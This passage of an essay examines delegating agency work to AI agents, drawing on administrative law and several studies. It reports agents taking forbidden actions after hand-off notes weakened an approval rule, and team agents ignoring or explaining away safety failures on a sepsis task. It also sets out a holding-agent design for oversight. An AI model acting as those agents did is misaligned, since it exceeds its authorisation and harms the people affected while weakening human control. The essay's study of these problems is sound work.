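Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested what happens to a rule that should stop an action when AI models hand off a task. In each invented office task, one AI reviewer correctly identified an obstacle, such as a missing security approval for sending a document. A model then wrote a hand-off note, and another model used the note to decide what to do, without seeing the full policy. In one example, the note mentioned the approval but called it a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the last model asked to send the document.

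In an experiment with 1,296 trials, notes that passed on the obstacle in full never weakened it, and no agent that received one chose a forbidden action. Notes that had been compressed several times weakened the obstacle in 97.2% of trials, and agents chose a forbidden action in 31.9%. Notes that left the next agent to sort out the approval weakened the obstacle less often, in 76.7% of trials, but led to a forbidden action more often, in 60.8%.

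These figures don't give a rate of loss per hand-off. A single model response simulated all the rounds of compression, and the researchers' comparisons between types of compression varied the wording and format as well as the number of rounds. They also designed many of the notes to put pressure on the rule. The trials show that a rule can stay in the text but lose its force, so an auditor who searches the briefs for the word "rent" might find it every time and still miss the problem.

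Sun and colleagues then tried to repair 64 of the notes. Agents working from the unrepaired notes chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring the full description of the obstacle reduced that rate to zero. Telling the agent to check for authorization before acting reduced it to 1.6%, even with the unrepaired notes, and giving the agent a record of permissions to consult reduced it to zero. These results support checking authorization just before the action, but a bad note can still mislead any other agent that uses it.

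In a related experiment, a repair that labeled the obstacle as a reason to stop eliminated forbidden actions, while one that added only the missing requirement left their rate at 73.4%. A brief for the benefits agents should therefore read "Do not send until the file contains the rent" rather than "Rent not yet confirmed".

### Eight agents and nobody in charge of safety

An instruction can reach every agent intact and still have little effect, because each agent treats it as another agent's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single AI agents with teams in which a manager agent split the work among eight coding agents. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.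 The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. An agency can't assume that a better model will make a better team, or that tests of a single agent will predict how a team behaves.

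The researchers had an AI model read the transcripts to check whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. They kept to their own modules, and they ignored problems elsewhere, explained them away or left them to others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Differences in testing, noticing and trying to fix the problem statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of it on the news task.

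Several obvious remedies didn't reliably work. Having agents review each other's code failed, even when the reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible also failed, as did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task.

Making one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with the power to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy also had the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work. With both measures, teams matched single agents again on the sepsis task, but on the news task, teams using one model, Claude Opus 4.6, stayed 8 points behind.

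Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models and treated the single agent's choice as the right one. Someone who cared more about cost might prefer the team's choice on the sepsis task. Still, the result fits what legislators wanted from the wiretap law, which made an identifiable person responsible and able to refuse. An AI safety lead can refuse but can't bear the consequences, so someone at the agency must still answer for its decisions.

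The safety lead also needs an agent with enough access to notice when a letter would cause harm, and attenuation tends to remove that access. The sending agent in the earlier example can't read files, so it can't discover that a household would miss its rent. Giving every agent wide access would solve this but remove the protection that narrow credentials provide. The manager could instead create one agent that is allowed to read every file and the agency head's original rule, but can otherwise only hold letters back. Even if it badly misread its instructions, it couldn't bill anyone. It should run on a different model from the other agents and use ordinary code to compare the repayment with the rent. Any letter it holds should go to a caseworker, not back to the orchestrator.

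## Is an AI system enough like an agency for this law to apply?

The law of delegation may not work for AI agents, because courts and legislatures developed it for agencies staffed by people. A caseworker who receives a held letter can refuse to send it. If her manager insists, she can resign, and a court can later call her to testify. The AI agents that wrote the letter have no job to resign from and can't take an oath.

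### The case for the comparison

Caputo argues that advanced AI systems resemble agencies in the ways that matter most. Both may know more than the people who delegate to them and have different aims from those people, so the limits and procedures that administrative law imposes on agencies could help with AI too.

Caputo applies these lessons to decisions about governing AI itself. For example, an AI company has to set the threshold at which it will fully evaluate a system's risks. An AI system could research and propose one if people gave it clear enough guidance, though an accountable person might still need to accept or reject it. A company also has limited resources for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Caputo thinks an AI system could reasonably allocate those resources if it had to explain its choices and a person approved any huge shift.

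His last example is computing power. Some chatbots already use "routers", which set how much computation each request gets. If access to computing power becomes essential to modern life, people may need rights against a company or government that cuts it off, much as benefits claimants have rights against an agency.

Caputo would also require AI systems to consider public comments and respond to them. He suggests reserving some matters, such as military uses of autonomous AI and critical risk thresholds, for people or for AI under close human direction. But he also uses thresholds as an example of what AI could propose. If the person who approves a proposed threshold examines it no more closely than Claude Code's users examined commands, the AI system has in effect set the threshold.

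He calls the analysis preliminary. He accepts that administrative law often doesn't fit the problems of governing AI, and leaves precise rules on when to delegate for later work.

The red-teaming example also has no equivalent of a court. Congress gives an agency its task, and judges independent of both review the result. The company, by contrast, would set the task, run the system and judge its explanation, and it would save money if the system found little to test. Even if the company copied the procedures of administrative law, nobody independent would enforce them unless a regulator or an outside auditor took the court's place.

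### Asking people to explain a program

A court can question the people who built or bought a program, but they may not be able to explain it. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses to decide how many hours of home care to give disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes how a legal aid lawyer, Kevin De Liban, sued on behalf of people who had lost an average of 43% of their hours.

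Officials admitted they didn't know how the system worked. During cross-examination, De Liban asked the algorithm's author, Brant Fries, to check one client's case by hand, and Fries found a mistake that nobody at the agency had caught. Fries accepted that there were probably other mistakes but had no systematic way to find them.

In Idaho, the state health agency built its own tool for allocating care. When lawyers questioned the employees responsible, each blamed someone else. The claimants' lawyer said "everybody was pointing around in a circle". Alexander Hamilton warned in the 1780s that if several people shared executive power, their "mutual accusations" could make it impossible to tell whom to blame.

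People testifying under oath can only tell a court what they know. When a nurse sets someone's hours, the court can at least question the nurse about that judgement. If a program sets them instead, the agency has to make sure beforehand that somebody understands the program well enough to testify.

### What removal means for software

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which Chief Justice Roberts quoted Hamilton's warning, is the leading recent statement of the idea that accountability depends on the power to dismiss people. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission without alleging inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds the statute allowed.

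On 29 June 2026 six Justices held that this protection from dismissal was unconstitutional. Roberts wrote that the President must be able to dismiss at will officials who exercise his power, so that they answer to him and he answers to the public. James Madison called this a "chain of dependence" in 1789. People then know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when officials use power badly. The Court left open whether the rule covers the Federal Reserve.

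The threat of dismissal gives an official a reason to be careful before she makes a decision. Dismissing her stops her from making more decisions and lets a successor take a different approach. An agency can achieve the same two things with a program by switching it off and installing another. But the program has no salary or career to lose, so the threat of being replaced gives it no reason to be careful.

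The threat can still affect people around the program, such as the manager who chose it and the contractor who hopes to renew the contract. Courts can also punish the agency. A state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using its algorithm because the public notice had never explained that it would replace human decision-makers. When the agency tried to get around the ruling with an emergency rule, the judge held it in contempt. In Michigan, people sued companies for helping create software that wrongly ended unemployment benefits. Madison's chain can therefore extend to software only if a particular person answers for using it.

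Switching a program off may also be harder than it looks. Suppose a benefits agency had 100 caseworkers who each handled 20 files a day, and it kept only ten of them after automating. If the manager switched the system off, those ten could handle only 200 of the 2,000 files the agency used to handle each day. She might leave a faulty system running because she didn't have enough staff to do its work. If she hired another contractor, its product might run on the same underlying model and make the same mistakes.

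In other ways software is easier to control than staff, which creates a different danger. An agency head who wanted to bill households in a district that had voted against the President would need many caseworkers to cooperate. Some might refuse, and one might call a journalist. With an AI system, the agency head might only need to change one instruction. Some models are trained to decline harmful requests, but their developers decide which ones, and an agency could choose a more compliant model.

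In her dissent in *Slaughter*, Justice Sotomayor argued that some government decisions should depend on judgement and expertise, and not only on who is in office. Quoting a 1935 ruling that the majority discarded, she wrote that an official who can be dismissed at will can't be relied on to stay independent of the person who can dismiss them. Software that immediately obeys every new instruction is even less independent than an official whom the President can dismiss.

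Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but didn't think electoral accountability was enough. Congress has let these agencies make rules and decide cases, so the President now has more influence over those powers too. He wrote that a business might survive an investigation by one agency, but perhaps not coordinated action by several. If many agencies used the same AI model, whoever controlled its instructions could coordinate them even more easily.

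### One mistake in every file

Suppose one of the 100 caseworkers misreads the rule about rent. She applies her mistake to 20 files a day, while her colleagues apply the rule correctly. If nobody notices for 500 working days, she will have mishandled 10,000 files. A program with the same error that handles all 2,000 files a day would mishandle as many in five days.

The program's mistake may also be harder to notice. Two neighbours with similar incomes might compare letters from different caseworkers and see that one letter must be wrong. If a program makes the same mistake in both letters, comparing them won't reveal it.

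Once somebody notices a mistake, though, it is much easier to correct in software. The agency can change the program in an afternoon and, if it kept the records, run all 10,000 files again to find out whom it owes money. To correct the caseworker's mistakes, it would have to retrain her and have someone reread two years of files. Caputo notes that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to explain and correct than people, and that they may make better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges. He also hopes that AI will ease the old trade-off between giving a delegate enough power to be useful and keeping it faithful to its purpose.

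The Arkansas case supports him in one respect. De Liban compared the algorithm's code and its handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had asked for help, and found many of the errors himself. He couldn't have read a nurse's reasoning that way. But the algorithm had only 17 pages of code. A modern language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a handbook, so an outsider would have to rely much more on testing.

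An agency also has to use these advantages. Idaho's agency knew that its tool would leave up to 15% of recipients with too little money, but never checked how many actually got too little. More than 18% of the records it used to build the tool contained incomplete or unbelievable information. It could have found both problems before cutting anyone's care.

Correcting a program isn't always simple either. A school district in Houston rated teachers with an algorithm that compared their students' progress with that of other students. A federal court noted that one wrong score could alter every other teacher's score. Fixing one rating properly might therefore mean recalculating all of them, and the district conceded that it wouldn't promptly correct errors.

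Even a quick correction can come too late. In August 2017 Michigan finished reviewing fraud findings linked to its automated unemployment system, reversed 64% of them, and promised to refund $21 million. (Calo and Citron also give an error rate of 85%, presumably for a different set of cases.) By then, some of the people accused had declared bankruptcy or lost their homes, which a refund couldn't easily undo.

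### Does automation remove the reason for having agencies?

Calo and Citron think these failures threaten the justification for having agencies. Courts let Congress delegate so much power to agencies largely because the modern world requires expertise and flexibility that Congress lacks. An agency that runs software it doesn't understand and can't adjust has neither. They argue that Congress could just as well buy the software itself.

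They accuse Coglianese and Lehr of confusing a legal test with the reasons behind it. A program may have a clear goal, and so appear to satisfy the intelligible principle test, even though the agency using it has given up the expertise that justified trusting the agency with the power.

Calo and Citron acknowledge that their evidence comes from lawsuits and so may overrepresent the worst systems, although many failures probably never reach court. Most of the cases involve state agencies. They accept that officials could learn how their systems work and keep some discretion, and they blame much of the turn to automation on legislatures that underfund agencies. They want agencies to keep using technology, but to choose technology that improves their work.

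The argument is also weaker now, because the systems they studied were crude. The Arkansas system cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". A current language model would be much less likely to make that mistake, and it may have more expertise in disability than the official who bought it. If Congress may rely on expertise it lacks, it's hard to see why an agency never could. Caputo counts this among the lessons of administrative law.

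But expertise was never the whole justification. Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter* that even technical experts almost always have to trade one value against another when they make policy. In the overpayment case, someone must still weigh unfair demands against missed overpayments, even if the model is very accurate, and the law gives that choice to the agency. An agency with an excellent model still has a reason to exist if its staff make this choice and defend it. If they leave the choice to the model, Calo and Citron's objection applies however accurate the model is.

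### How people react

Legitimacy also depends on whether the public accepts the arrangement. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) with an online survey experiment in Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed answers from 1,198 people.

Each participant read three descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. For each one, participants were randomly assigned to read about either people doing the work or AI doing it with clear benefits. Some of the AI descriptions added a paragraph about a drawback: the government would come to depend on AI, people couldn't fully contest its decisions, or its workings were opaque. Participants then rated their trust in government and how much they felt they were losing control, for example because "anonymous forces" made decisions that affected their lives.

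Reading only about the benefits of AI raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the sense of losing control from 4.14 to 4.50 on a scale from 1 to 7. Descriptions that included a drawback raised that sense to between 5.36 and 5.43 and reduced trust below the level for human officials. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of people who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

This is good evidence that the descriptions changed people's answers. But the descriptions of human work had no added paragraph about officials who are hard to question or replace, so the experiment can't show whether people object to these problems more when AI causes them. It also measured how people felt just after reading about a hypothetical system, not how much control they actually had.

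People felt less in control even when the description mentioned only benefits, so better service alone may not reassure them. This result was the smaller one, but it may be the most useful. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early gains lead governments to use more AI until people notice what they have given up. An agency could respond by offering appeals and keeping enough trained staff to take over from the AI. The experiment didn't test whether such safeguards would restore the sense of control.

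### Lawyers disagree about what the doctrine is for

Anyone who borrows from administrative law also has to deal with its disputes. Gorsuch wants courts to enforce the nondelegation doctrine more strictly so that Congress makes the laws itself. Froomkin, in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Structure of the Executive*, argues that this would harm Congress, which the doctrine is supposed to protect. On this view, the doctrine exists to stop legislative power from accumulating outside Congress, and Congress can often pursue its aims best by delegating to agencies.

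Froomkin thinks the real danger is broad power held by the President. An agency usually has a limited field, internal checks and procedures to follow, while a President can act alone across the whole government. Courts should therefore look harder at statutes that delegate to the President directly. Froomkin also reports that the legal scholar Cynthia Farina reads the Constitution as giving Congress authority to delegate and warned that a stricter doctrine could block changes with lasting support from both parties.

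*Slaughter* complicates this view because the President can now dismiss the heads of commissions that were more independent when Froomkin wrote. The commissions still have limited fields and procedures.

Froomkin's distinction, applied to software, would favour a system that handles only overpayments under published procedures. A general-purpose model that makes decisions for twenty agencies would be more like a President than an agency, because it would concentrate power over unrelated parts of people's lives.

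The two sides would also give the benefits manager different advice. Froomkin points out that many conservatives accept that subordinates may use the President's executive power as long as he supervises them. By the same logic, Congress's delegates might be able to use legislative power as long as Congress can countermand their decisions. On this reasoning, the manager could give the AI agent a fairly loose instruction, such as "recover the money where fair", provided she could really stop or change what it did. Gorsuch thinks whoever holds the power must make the important policy choices and leave only the details to others, even if they keep a veto. On his view, the manager would need a rule about rent and wages before she switched the system on.
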